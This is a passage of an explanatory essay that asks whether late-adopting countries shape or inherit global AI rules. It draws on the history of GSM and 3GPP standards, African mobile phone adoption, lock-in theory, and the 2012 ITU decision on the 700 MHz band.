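# Do countries that adopt AI late shape its global rules or inherit them? Evidence from mobile phones, mobile money and African AI policy

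## Late adoption, rules and influence: what the question means

Late-adopting economies are countries where a technology comes into wide use years after it did in the leading countries. Most countries are late adopters of artificial intelligence (AI) and buy or borrow systems that companies built elsewhere, mainly in the United States and China. Governments, companies and technical committees are now writing rules for AI, including AI safety standards, which are rules, tests or procedures meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Rule-makers are countries that change the content of international rules, while rule-takers apply rules whose content others settled. Whether late adopters of AI can be rule-makers is an open question, and the history of mobile phones and mobile money may help answer it. Mobile money means accounts for storing and sending money by phone, usually with the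 help of agents who take in and pay out cash.

### Norms, laws and standards

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not a law or technical document states it. Political scientists often use the definition in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998): "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The expected behavior depends on who the actor is. For example, many people now expect the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, to test it for dangerous abilities before release, but they don't expect this of a hospital that buys a chatbot.

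A law binds people whether they accept it or not, and a regulator or court enforces it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is an example. A standard is a written specification or procedure for products or organisations to meet, and following one is usually voluntary. For instance, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses.

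The Carnegie Endowment (2017) noted that people in policy discussions and the press often use "norm" for other kinds of policy instrument. The mistake matters when measuring influence, because a government can get a sentence into a declaration without changing anyone's expectations.

Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, treat standards as instruments of governance, though standards look like the least political of the three. Laws often rely on them. Under the AI Act, a company that meets an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, so the committee that drafts the standard decides much of what the law requires in practice. Büthe and Mattli found in *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology* that ISO and IEC procedures reward early involvement. Countries that adopt a technology late have fewer experts to send to committees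 at the start.

### Adoption lag and intensity of use

Adoption lag is the time between a technology's first wide use somewhere and its arrival in a given country. Intensity of use is how much a country uses the technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the country's income. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates both for 25 technologies and 139 countries over two centuries. Plots of each technology's use over time have much the same shape in every country, but later adoption shifts the curve to the right and lower intensity shifts it down.

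The adoption lag, counted from the year of invention, averaged 42 years across all the technologies. It was 130 years for mechanised spindles, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. Intensity of use in non-Western countries averaged 47% of the Western level. Over time, lags shrank everywhere and fastest outside the West, but the gap in intensity widened for newer inventions. In the median non-Western country, the internet's penetration rate was about a third of the Western rate, according to Comin's paper for a 2014 Brookings roundtable, *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*.

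These results come from technologies older than today's AI, but they matter for rule-making. A country with a short adoption lag may get a technology while the rules for it are still unsettled. If it uses the technology less intensively, though, it has fewer firms, engineers and officials who know it well enough to argue about those rules.

Neither measure shows who first found a particular use for a technology. Kenya adopted mobile phones late but was an early adopter of mobile money, through the M-Pesa service that the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. Economists call this leapfrogging, and Comin gives phone-based financial services as one example, though he thinks people overstate its importance. He argues that rich countries found even more uses for the same devices, and that companies usually need experience with a predecessor technology before they can find a profitable use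 for a new one.

The intensity figures support his argument about whether leapfrogging closes the income gap, but influence over rules can depend on a country's experience with a single service. If one country has most of the world's users of a service, its regulator has seen frauds, failures and complaints that no other regulator has seen, and foreign officials have a reason to ask how it handled them. That can be true of a country that remains poor and uses most technologies lightly.

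### Why early choices last

Economists have a theory of why latecomers inherit what others chose. W. Brian Arthur explains it with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road, with no preference for one or the other. Once slightly more drivers keep to the left, keeping left becomes safer, and soon everyone does it. A chance event on the first day, such as a dog running into the road, could have determined which side everyone ended up using.

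Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned this into a model. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people choose it, which Arthur calls increasing returns. Suppose that A's supporters value A at 10 and B at 8, that B's supporters value B at 10 and A at 8, and that each earlier buyer adds 0.1 to a technology's value. While the two are close, everyone picks their favourite. Once A leads by more than 20 buyers, the lead gives it an advantage of more than 2 points, so B's supporters also choose A, as does every later buyer. The tipping point is the strength of the initial preference divided by the value each earlier buyer adds, here 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

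This is lock-in, which can happen even when every buyer is rational and well informed, and the winner need not be the better technology. It is hard to undo because a subsidy for B would have to cover the whole gap, which grows with each purchase. A country that enters the market after the tipping point chooses A even if its own conditions favour B, and its choice doesn't change the outcome.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) tells the best-known story of lock-in. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming, and the manufacturer Remington finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 typewriters with this layout. Rival designs without the jamming problem soon appeared, some with more sensible keyboards. When touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, its teachers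 designed it for Remington's layout. Other manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

David gives three causes. Typists' skills had to match their machines, the system became cheaper as more people used the same layout, and people could not recover what they had spent on learning that layout. International technical rules share these features. A phone must work with the network, manufacturers save money when they build to one specification, and an operator that has bought one kind of equipment cannot cheaply replace it with another.

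David left open how widely the theory applies. Arthur assumed that nobody owns the competing technologies, but companies hold patents on many modern ones and can use prices to steer buyers. According to a sceptical entry on path dependence hosted by FindLaw, lock-in does economic harm only where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching would cost little. Inheriting a rule therefore doesn't necessarily harm a late adopter, and one that inherits a good standard saves the expense of developing it.

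### What latecomers can gain

The case for latecomers goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who called countries that industrialised late "backward". Karl Marx had written that advanced countries show less developed ones what their own future looks like. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth. He argued that a latecomer could follow a different path because it was late, borrowing advanced technology and building new institutions to replace what it lacked. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, sums up the European pattern: England industrialised through free markets, Germany created large banks to supply the missing capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state took a larger and more direct role.

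Early adopters may also be at a disadvantage. David cites the economist Thorstein Veblen, who called this "the penalties of taking the lead" and gave the example of Britain's undersized railway wagons. A country can skip older equipment if it hasn't already installed it, as many African countries did when they built mobile networks with few landlines in place.

The same reasoning extends to law, although Gerschenkron did not apply it there. A country with no statute on phone payments has nothing to repeal, and it may have no powerful company that profits from existing rules. Its regulator can write rules to fit the service as it operates. But such a country often also lacks trained inspectors and courts with relevant experience.

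Fishlow notes other weaknesses. Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the domestic interests that try to control an active state, and he gave failed cases no central place in the theory. An advantage in one historical setting can also become a disadvantage in another. For the question of global rules, the largest gap is that Gerschenkron set out to explain how latecomers changed themselves, as German banks changed German industry, and not whether other countries copied latecomers' institutions.

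So the two theories apply to different situations. Lock-in is strongest where a shared system already exists and newcomers must connect to it, as with the radio link between a phone and a mast. Latecomers have more room to shape the rules where a use is new and nobody has yet written any for it.

### How American, Chinese and European rules reach other countries

Countries can also receive rules without negotiating them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how in the 2023 book *Digital Empires* and, more briefly, in an essay drawn from it, *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*. Bradford identifies three centres of power over digital technology, each of which exports its model through a different channel. The United States' model is market-driven, China's is state-driven and the European Union's is rights-driven.

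American influence spreads through companies. In 2022, 40% of the world's population had a Facebook account, so decisions that Facebook's owner Meta made in California about speech and privacy applied to users whose governments had no part in them. China gains influence when its firms build networks and data centres abroad, often with Chinese state loans, because later equipment has to work with what is already there. In Bradford's example, China's Export-Import Bank lent Pakistan $124.7 million and waived most of the interest, and in return Pakistan chose Huawei as its 5G supplier without competitive bidding. Chinese technical standards can thus become the default through Arthur's mechanism, helped by state loans.

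The EU spreads its rules through its market. Large companies want to sell there, and they often find it cheaper to run one worldwide policy than several, so they apply the strictest rule everywhere. Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Meta, for example, chose to extend the protections of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, to all of its 2.2 billion users before the law took effect in 2018. Governments copied the law too. By Bradford's count, nearly 150 countries had privacy laws in 2023, most of them resembling the EU's. Once enough countries have similar laws, Bradford argues, a government finds it hard to justify a different one.

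In Bradford's account, some countries choose to take their rules from others. Many governments welcome Chinese loans and equipment, and many copy European law because they think it good. But the account is mainly about the influence of the three centres on other countries. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, objects that it makes those countries look like mere recipients, and examines the African Union's AI strategy as a reason to doubt this.

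### A test of influence

Copying, consent and influence can look alike from outside, since in each case a country ends up with a rule that other countries share. Three questions help to separate them:

- Did the proposal come from late adopters?
- Did the leading countries oppose it, or at least not plan it?
- Did the final rule change, and do others now follow it?

The question about origin excludes cases where a late adopter only votes for or signs somebody else's text. Origin can be hard to establish, because foreign consultants and donors sometimes help governments draft their proposals. A proposal can also begin outside international meetings, as when a central bank invents a way of supervising a new service and other regulators adopt it.

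The question about the leading countries is meant to establish whether a rule would have been adopted anyway. If the United States, China and the EU already wanted it, its adoption is little evidence of anyone else's influence. The evidence is strongest when late adopters overcame the leaders' open opposition. It is weaker when the leaders had not planned the outcome, since they may not have cared about it.

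Late adopters gain little by changing a text that nobody applies, as many declarations show. Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages for norms: a norm emerges, spreads quickly in a "cascade", and is finally taken for granted. Many proposals never get past the first stage. Any change should also be measured against the text that the leading countries wanted, because late adopters who block or soften a harmful rule have exercised influence even if the result looks like the status quo.

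A 2012 decision at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where states agree on radio spectrum, is a promising case for this test because African and Arab states pressed for a change that was not on the agenda.

Attending a meeting does not by itself meet any of the three parts of the test. A delegate can sit through a conference without proposing anything, facing any objection or changing the organisers' draft. In July 2026 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with participants from across the world. Spiniello is concerned that such participation can be formally broad while control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts stays concentrated. Absence from a meeting does not prove a lack of influence either. European privacy rules spread through Meta's worldwide policy without an international meeting, and a late adopter's rule could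 in principle spread the same way if enough companies or regulators found it worth copying.

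## How countries inherited mobile phone standards

South Africa opened its first GSM networks in 1994, only three years after Finland opened the world's first. GSM was the standard for most of the world's early digital mobile phones, and European officials and engineers had been working on it since 1982. African countries adopted GSM after its design was finished, and the same has largely been true of 3G, 4G and 5G.

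### How European administrations made GSM

In the early 1980s a car phone from one European country was useless in most of the others, because the Nordic countries, Britain, West Germany and France had chosen incompatible analogue systems. In 1982 CEPT, an organisation of Europe's state post and telephone bodies, set up a committee called the Groupe Spécial Mobile to design one digital system for its members. The system was named GSM after the committee's initials, which now stand for Global System for Mobile Communications.

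The committee first decided what the system had to do, including roaming, which lets people use the same phone on another country's network. In 1986 it tested eight competing radio designs in Paris. Most delegations preferred a narrowband design, but France and West Germany had backed a different one, and ministers had to reach a deal in 1987. Later that year operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum promising to build networks to the shared standard, and the European Community told its member states to reserve the same frequencies for it. Manufacturers therefore knew they would have customers before their products were ready to sell.

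In 1989 CEPT handed the work to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a new body that companies could join alongside governments. *Comparison of Wireless Standards-Setting* contrasts this "highly politicized European model" with the United States, where temporary alliances of companies sponsored competing standards, and with Japan, which set a national standard. Most other countries had no model of their own, and in the analogue generation many lacked the technical capacity to develop a standard. When China and South Korea sponsored standards for 3G, the remaining countries again had to choose among the competing standards.

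CEPT admitted only European administrations, so no African government could have sat on the committee that designed GSM even if it had asked to.

### Why small markets took the common standard

Suppose it costs $100 million to design a handset for a new standard, however many the manufacturer makes. If the standard serves a single country that buys 5 million handsets, the design adds $20 to the cost of each. If it serves a market of 500 million handsets, the design adds 20 cents. The small country's own standard would have to be worth at least $19.80 more to each user than the shared standard. If users would pay only $5 more for a phone that suited local conditions, the country would need to buy about 19 million handsets to break even.

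These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to chips, base stations and test equipment. A country with its own standard would also lose roaming. Real phone prices fell a long way. In 2005 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, pooled orders from operators in developing countries, and Motorola agreed to supply up to six million basic GSM phones at under $40 each. Later that year the price dropped below $30. No manufacturer could have designed a phone from scratch for only six million buyers and sold it at that price.

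Adding a local feature to the common standard is much cheaper than writing a separate standard. A feature that costs $5 million to design adds one cent to the cost of each handset if it is spread over 500 million handsets, but $1 if it is spread over 5 million. A country with a small market therefore gains most from influencing the standard while a committee is still writing it, because the feature it needs can then go into everyone's phones. Once manufacturers have started production, the country must pay for the feature alone or do without it.

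### How mobile phones spread in Africa

Africa's first cellular services were analogue and expensive. Telecel began in Kinshasa, in what was then Zaire, in 1986 and sold mainly to officials and businesspeople. South Africa licensed Vodacom and MTN in 1993, and both opened GSM networks the next year. In Uganda, Celtel started in 1995 and MTN in 1998. Nigeria auctioned GSM licences in January 2001 for $285 million each. When service began that August, the country had roughly half a million fixed lines for more than 120 million people.

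Prepaid airtime brought in customers whom the phone companies had ignored. Contracts required a bank account, a postal address and a credit record, but anyone with the money for a scratch card could use prepaid. The idea came from outside Africa. Portugal's TMN sold a prepaid GSM service from 1995, and Vodacom followed in South Africa in 1996. Prepaid suited people with small and irregular incomes, and it became the normal way to pay across the continent.

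In 1999 Uganda became the first African country with more mobile subscribers than fixed lines. Africa as a whole passed that point in 2001, a year before the world did. Economists Jenny Aker and Isaac Mbiti estimate that 11% of Africans lived within reach of a mobile signal in 1999 and 60% in 2008, while subscriptions rose from 16 million in 2000 to 376 million in 2008.

Mobile broadband now covers 91% of Africans, but only 28% use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026). The gap is clearest for 5G, which 53 operators in 29 African markets had launched by September 2025, according to GSMA Intelligence's *5G in Africa 2025* (2025). Only 1.2% of internet users in sub-Saharan Africa were on 5G in 2024, and more than half of mobile connections there still used 3G, according to UN figures in Semafor's *Sub-Saharan Africa's 5G rollout stumbles* (2025). Comin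 and Mestieri also found that adoption lags shrank for older technologies while differences in intensity of use remained.

### What governments and operators decided for themselves

The GSM specifications cover how a phone connects to a network, but not how many operators a country has, what a call costs or who may sell airtime. African governments and companies made those decisions, and the results differed widely between countries with the same equipment. Uganda let in a second national operator in 1998, and within a year it had more mobile subscribers than fixed lines. Ethiopia kept a state monopoly on mobile service until 2021, when it licensed a consortium led by Kenya's Safaricom.

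Pricing was also local. Nigeria's first GSM operators charged by the minute, so a ten-second call cost as much as a full minute. In 2003 the Nigerian-owned company Globacom entered the market with billing by the second, and its rivals followed.

An African operator also abolished roaming charges well before Europe did. In September 2006 Celtel launched One Network in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Customers who crossed a border paid local rates for calls, received calls free and could top up with local airtime. By the end of 2007 the service covered twelve African countries. The European Union began capping roaming charges in 2007 and did not abolish them for most travellers until 2017.

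Celtel's offer applied only where the company owned both the home network and the one being visited, and customers who travelled elsewhere paid the usual surcharge. Nor was the company wholly African. Its founder, the engineer Mo Ibrahim, was born in Sudan, but it had its headquarters in the Netherlands and had belonged to a Kuwaiti operator since 2005. Celtel dropped the surcharge on its own networks without needing to change GSM, because the standard already allowed phones to register on foreign networks and the surcharge was a commercial decision. A region that adopts a technology late can thus be the first to offer a service without changing the underlying standard, as later happened with mobile money.

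Governments sometimes used their control in ways that slowed adoption. The GSMA estimates that taxes and duties on devices brought African governments $20 billion in 2025, out of $45 billion from the whole mobile sector. The GSMA represents operators and wants these taxes cut, but a tax on a cheap phone does cancel some of the saving from the common standard. A government can remove the tax without consulting any standards body.

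### How 3GPP makes standards now

At the end of 1998 ETSI moved its work on 3G into a partnership with standards bodies from Japan, South Korea and the United States, as *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication* recounts. This was the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, or 3GPP, which has since written the specifications for 4G and 5G as well. Chinese and Indian bodies joined later, making seven partners in all. Under the current working procedures of 3GPP (2025), a standard takes shape in five steps:

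1. A company, university or public body joins one of the seven regional bodies and then registers as a member of 3GPP.
2. Members propose a piece of work, such as a new radio feature, and one of 3GPP's technical specification groups approves it.
3. Members send written proposals, known as contributions, to a working group, whose delegates debate and revise them at meetings around the world.
4. The working group tries to reach consensus on a text, which the technical specification group then approves.
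5. The regional bodies publish the text as their own standard, and members use the results in their submissions to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

If members cannot agree, the chair may call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast. A member normally earns its vote by attending two in-person meetings of a group and loses it after missing three in a row. A member that cannot send a delegate may ask another member to present its view. It can send papers for the chair to introduce only in exceptional cases, and the chair may decline.

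Multinationals often register several subsidiaries as separate members. A corporate group can cast at most 16 votes in one ballot, and at most 8 through any one regional body. Even with this cap, a large company can cast far more votes than a member with one office and one vote.

Patents are the main reason to put engineers into this work. A company whose patented method becomes part of a standard can charge a licence fee to every manufacturer that uses it. Companies with many such patents can swap licences, while a newcomer with none has to pay. *From 2G TO 3G* describes how much trouble GSM licensing caused in the mid-1990s and how leading companies then devised a 3G Patent Platform to quantify fair licensing terms. Countries that only buy phones pay these fees as part of the price and receive none.

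### Who writes the contributions

ETSI published this count of 3GPP members for November 2023:

| Regional body | Members |
|---|---|
| ETSI (Europe) | 477 |
| CCSA (China) | 180 |
| ATIS (United States) | 70 |
| TSDSI (India) | 65 |
| ARIB and TTC (Japan) | 45 |
| TTA (South Korea) | 28 |
| Total | 865 |

No African standards body is a partner, although bodies from any region can apply. African organisations can join through ETSI, as organisations from several other regions do.

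Most 3GPP members contribute little to its standards. *Understanding the Difference Between Participants and Contributors in a Standard-Development Process* (Casaccia, Petrovčič and Vuong, 2024) counts about 550 member companies after merging subsidiaries. Six of them (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) wrote 54% of the almost one million contributions made from 2016 to October 2023, while more than 300 wrote none. ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024) credits Huawei with 95,411 contributions by June 2024, of which 39% were approved.

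Casaccia and colleagues work for Qualcomm, which earns licence fees and has an interest in showing that a few companies do the hard work. They also warn that a contribution can range from a corrected sentence to the result of months of simulation. Patent declarations are a better guide to where the valuable decisions are made. Two working groups, both concerned with the radio link, account for 93% of the patents that companies have declared essential to 5G.

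African participation is very low by any of these measures. A February 2021 list from 3GPP (2021) shows members' attendance at six meetings of the group that specifies connections within the radio network. Only two members are recognisably African, Botswana's communications regulator and South Africa's Telkom, and neither had attended any of the six. The list doesn't give members' countries, so this count could miss an African member. Fourteen Nokia companies held votes in the group, which had 152 votes in total.

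Multinational operators might have represented their African customers. Vodafone and Orange each had a delegate at all six meetings, but both also had large European businesses to look after. Bharti Airtel, the Indian company that bought most of Celtel's old networks, did not attend any, and neither did Transsion, the Chinese manufacturer whose brands dominate the African phone market.

### Were Africans excluded?

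In *Africa's Non-inclusion in Defining Fifth Generation Mobile Networks*, Gertjan van Stam (2018) argues that the standard-setting process has in effect shut Africans out of defining 3G, 4G and 5G. Van Stam worked for the Dutch national operator before moving to a government research centre in Zimbabwe. A small group of operators and manufacturers, all based in Europe, North America and Asia, chooses the priorities, and Africans then receive the result as already settled. Van Stam calls this "super-colonialism" because companies as well as states do the colonising.

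Van Stam's argument draws on conversations with engineers in Africa, Europe and North America between 2010 and 2016. He points to a 3GPP workshop in Phoenix in September 2015, where participants from three continents other than Africa began to define the 5G radio network. He says designers aimed for very high data rates, dense clusters of devices and delays of about a millisecond, which mean little in rural areas where people live far apart and transport is limited. He suggests that African engineers might have started from the continent's plentiful unused spectrum and looked for ways to share it.

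Van Stam gives no count of African participants, but the membership figures support his claim that hardly any took part. Whether they were "excluded" depends on the cause. He concedes that 3GPP meetings are open and driven by contributions, and the rules bar nobody on grounds of nationality. For GSM, however, CEPT's membership did shut Africans out.

Low participation is not limited to Africa. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, counted 764 members from 45 countries and regions in October 2021, so most of the world's states had no member. More than half of the companies that had joined never wrote a contribution. A telecoms company in Paraguay or Nepal is in much the same position as one in Malawi.

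The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, makes a useful comparison because it has no membership requirement. Anyone may join a working group and propose a change. Yet Research ICT Africa's *Mapping African Digital Infrastructures (Part 3)* found that 15 of the 9,170 documents the IETF had published by January 2022 came from Africa, about 0.16%. This suggests that formal barriers are not the main obstacle to African participation in setting standards. Four African participants told the researchers that discussions assume a great deal of technical knowledge and take place in English, and that many decisions take shape in hallway conversations that people attending online cannot join. Few Africans can afford to travel to the meetings.

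Roger Hislop, a South African engineer, blamed low African attendance at standards meetings more on a lack of awareness and confidence than on money. In TechCentral in March 2016, he described a meeting in Macau of the IEEE committee that writes the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards. Almost a thousand people attended, and he was the only one who had flown in from Africa. He wrote that the group he had recently joined had already elected him to chair a task group. His experience is good evidence that a newcomer can be welcome, but he worked for a large internet company, and a university or regulator in a poorer country would find the fares harder to pay.

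Hislop also gave an example of what African participation could achieve. About 250 small companies in South Africa were sending Wi-Fi signals over 15 to 20 kilometres, much further than Wi-Fi's designers intended. He suggested a variant of the standard with a timing signal ten microseconds longer, which would extend the range to 30 kilometres. If the committee adopted it, chip makers would build it in. Like the one-cent feature in the handset example, the change would be cheap as part of the standard, but South African companies would have had to pay far more to commission it themselves.

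China's rise in 3GPP shows that a latecomer can become a leading member. By SESEC's figures, Chinese organisations held 17% of the chair and vice-chair posts in its technical groups in 2012 and 36% in 2021. But China had a huge home market and two equipment makers, Huawei and ZTE, that could pay for research and recover the cost through sales and patents. No African country has a company like them. Taking part requires full-time engineers, constant travel and a research budget, which keeps most poor countries out about as effectively as a rule would, even if nobody intended this.

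It is harder to say how much Africans lost by their absence. Van Stam is right that 5G's headline features meet few rural needs, and the 1.2% figure fits his view. But most Africans who are offline already live within reach of mobile broadband. GSMA attributes their being offline to the price of devices, missing skills and social barriers. A different radio standard would do little about skills or social barriers. Cheaper phones would help, and the common standard has been an advantage in making them cheaper.

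African governments take part more readily in the ITU, where every member state has a seat. African and Arab states won their 2012 decision on the 700 MHz band there, and India used the ITU to get a rural test into the requirements for 5G. *SG13 Regional Group for Africa* (ITU, 2025) lists eleven papers from seven countries that the ITU's regional group for Africa on future networks received in January 2025. Namibia's regulator wanted the group to study satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones, and Ghana wrote about shutting down old networks. Several other papers dealt with how to take part at all, including Tunisie Telecom's proposal for a questionnaire on African participation.

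Preparation has become more organised since then. African officials met in Accra in April 2026 to plan for the ITU's 2028 standardisation assembly, according to GIFEC's *1st African Preparatory Meeting for WTSA-28 (APM-1)* (2026). The African Telecommunications Union has also agreed to write technical contributions with India's standards body, TSDSI, as reported in Telecomlive's *TSDSI, ATU ink pact for collaboration on 5G, 6G, AI, rural broadband*. TSDSI is one of 3GPP's seven partners, so an African proposal could reach a 3GPP working group through a TSDSI member.

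## How African and Arab states changed a radio rule, and India a 5G test

The ITU holds a World Radiocommunication Conference every three or four years to revise the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of radio frequencies. When the conference met in Geneva in January 2012, Arab and African states asked it to open the frequencies from 694 to 790 MHz, the 700 MHz band, to mobile networks. The request was not on the agenda, television broadcasters already used the band, and European governments objected. Four weeks later the conference agreed to the change, but delayed it until after the next conference in 2015.

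Signals below 1 GHz travel further than higher-frequency signals, so an operator needs fewer masts to cover the same area. That makes low frequencies especially useful to poor countries with scattered populations.

### Regions, blocs and votes

The Radio Regulations include a table showing which services, such as television, mobile phones and aircraft navigation, may use each band. Allocating a band to mobile service lets countries use it for phones but doesn't oblige them to. Where television and mobile are "co-primary", neither has priority over the other. A government can do much as it likes within its borders if it doesn't interfere with its neighbours' signals. But manufacturers pay attention to the table, because a mobile allocation that covers many countries is likely to create a large market for phones that use the band.

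The table has a column for each of three regions. Region 1 covers Europe, Africa, the Arab countries, the former Soviet Union and Mongolia. Region 2 is the Americas, and Region 3 is most of the rest of Asia and Oceania. Governments drew these boundaries in 1947, when European states still ruled most of Africa and used their colonies' votes to control the ITU.

Each state has one vote, but states usually prepare joint proposals through regional blocs. Region 1 has four:

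- CEPT, the European organisation whose committee began GSM, had 48 members in 2012. It adopts a common proposal if at least ten members support it and no more than six oppose it.
- The African Telecommunications Union (ATU) had 44 members.
- The Arab Spectrum Management Group represented 22 countries, some of which also belonged to the ATU.
- The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC) brought together Russia and other former Soviet states, several of which were also in CEPT.

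*European influence in ITU-R*, by Elmoghazi, Whalley and Irvine, gives the fullest account of the conference. They interviewed 27 delegates, regulators, ITU officials and company representatives, and Elmoghazi had taken part in ITU radio meetings for several years. CEPT's preparatory group met eight times before the conference and the ATU three times. Most African countries had no position on most of the agenda. Several interviewees remembered that "before 1992, you never heard an African country speak".

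Delegates rarely vote. They look for consensus because a rule that half a region rejects is much less useful. The possibility of a vote still affects the bargaining.

### What Arab and African states wanted

In 2006 the countries of Region 1, together with Iran, agreed a plan in Geneva that reserved 470 to 862 MHz for digital television. The 2007 radio conference opened the top of that range, 790 to 862 MHz, to mobile networks in Region 1 from 2015. The Americas and nine countries in Region 3 could use frequencies from 698 MHz up for mobile. African states' joint proposal in 2007 had supported mobile use above 806 MHz and opposed it below.

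By 2012 African and Arab states had changed their minds. In many of these countries other services already occupied much of the 800 MHz band, and their delegates said that only 790 to 816 MHz was free, or 26 of the band's 72 MHz. Europeans thought of the 700 MHz band as a second "digital dividend", the spectrum freed when television switches from analogue to digital, but for Arab and African states it was arguably the first. They also expected cheaper phones, since manufacturers would be making equipment for the same band in Asia and the Americas.

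Arab and African delegates tried to fit the request into an existing agenda item. Broadcasters had pushed in 2007 for studies of whether television and phones could coexist in the 800 MHz band, hoping the results would restrict the phones. Instead, the studies found no need for new mandatory rules. The delegates argued that the same conclusion held just below 790 MHz, so the conference could decide at once.

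### How the conference reached a compromise

According to a note by the Radio Spectrum Policy Group (RSPG), which advises the European Commission, CEPT countries opposed the request unanimously at first because it was not on the agenda. They had other reasons too. European broadcasters held long licences in the band and said that 60% of households received television over the air. Governments had just been through a slow and costly dispute with broadcasters over the 800 MHz band. European phone companies were still launching services in that band and were in no hurry for more spectrum, which might have let in new competitors. The RCC added that nobody had studied the effect on its aircraft navigation systems.

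The proposal had appeared only at the end of 2011, after CEPT's last preparatory meeting. Some delegates flew home at weekends to consult their ministers, and many broadcasters had sent nobody to Geneva. One interviewee told Elmoghazi and colleagues that the Europeans were annoyed because "for the first time they are not in control".

European countries disagreed behind their common position. France relied heavily on television broadcast from masts, while Belgium had cable and Germany had satellite. Some governments hoped to auction the band to phone companies later. Europe's large manufacturers and international operators also stood to gain from a band in use worldwide.

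As the argument went on, delegates began to expect a vote. Nigeria had reminded the conference in writing that African countries were a majority in Region 1. States from other regions could vote too, and the result was uncertain. A defeat would have damaged the European countries' standing in their own region, which gave them a reason to settle.

The conference chairman came from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had first made the proposal, and he also chaired the Arab bloc. He could have called a vote on whether to discuss the band, but he instead brought the heads of the regional blocs together and later wrote a compromise himself. When he asked the ITU's permanent radio staff for advice, they replied that a conference is sovereign and may take up any subject. The 1995 conference had set a recent precedent when, under pressure from the American company Teledesic, it allocated spectrum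 to satellite networks that were not on its agenda.

Elmoghazi and colleagues think the procedure was still improper, because the conference should first have decided whether it had the authority to add the item. A neutral chairman might have reached the same compromise, but having a chairman from the UAE encouraged the companies that supported the proposal.

The terms are in ITU's *Resolution 232 (WRC-12)* (2012):

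- Mobile service became co-primary with television from 694 to 790 MHz throughout Region 1.
- The change would take effect immediately after the 2015 conference.
- The 2015 conference could move the lower edge of 694 MHz and would set the technical conditions, after further studies.
- The ITU's staff would help developing countries redraw their television plans.

The resolution also required countries to get agreement from states with aircraft navigation systems in the band. Several European countries accepted it only with a written statement of their great reluctance. In its note, the RSPG emphasises what Europe kept, including time for studies and each country's freedom to continue using the band for television.

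The 2015 conference confirmed the allocation. In its resolution, the ITU noted that some parts of Region 1 had replanned their television channels or committed to doing so, while others had not started. Europe had objected, but the head of the RSPG said soon after the conference that it had followed "quite happily", and the UK dropped its plan to keep the band for television. In 2017 the EU told its members to open the band to mobile broadband by mid-2020.

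African states also prepared differently afterwards. In 2013 the ATU set up the African Spectrum Working Group, a steering group of 19 member states, to coordinate positions for international conferences. African governments reworked their shared television plan to fit below 694 MHz, using 31 rounds of calculation, compared with four at the 2006 conference.

### Whose proposal was it?

The UAE needed the band less than almost any other country. Its phone companies held on average more than 140 MHz of paired spectrum each, compared with less than 80 MHz for German companies. Elmoghazi and colleagues conclude that the government, which owned large stakes in both national operators, wanted a leading international role. Qatar and Kuwait joined it first, followed by the rest of the Arab bloc and then the African states. The UAE is rich and has well-developed networks, so it hardly counts as a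 late adopter.

The mobile industry also wanted the band. Companies lobbied the Arab and African blocs before the conference and promoted the idea at an ATU summit in Nairobi in November 2011, and the summit then recommended it. Given the position African states took in 2007, lobbying probably helped change their minds.

But African states had a need that the UAE lacked, because other services were already using their 800 MHz band. Egypt and Nigeria were among the main advocates in Geneva, and African governments later put considerable work into replanning television frequencies. The evidence fits an alliance in which a rich Arab state started the campaign, companies promoted it, and African states provided much of the reason for it and many of the potential votes.

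### Why they could not choose the equipment

An allocation does not settle how networks divide up a band. Most mobile networks at these frequencies use two blocks, one for phones to transmit and one for masts. By 2012 the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), the bloc for Region 3, had a plan for the 700 MHz band and CEPT had one for the 800 MHz band:

| Plan | Phones transmit (MHz) | Masts transmit (MHz) | Width of each block (MHz) |
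|---|---|---|---|
| APT, 700 MHz | 703–748 | 758–803 | 45 |
| CEPT, 800 MHz | 832–862 | 791–821 | 30 |
| Later agreement for Region 1, 700 MHz | 703–733 | 758–788 | 30 |

The APT's upper block ends at 803 MHz and CEPT's lower block begins at 791 MHz, so they overlap by 12 MHz. A country cannot give the same 12 MHz to two networks in the same place. Only the 33 MHz from 758 to 791 MHz in the APT's upper block is clear of the European plan.

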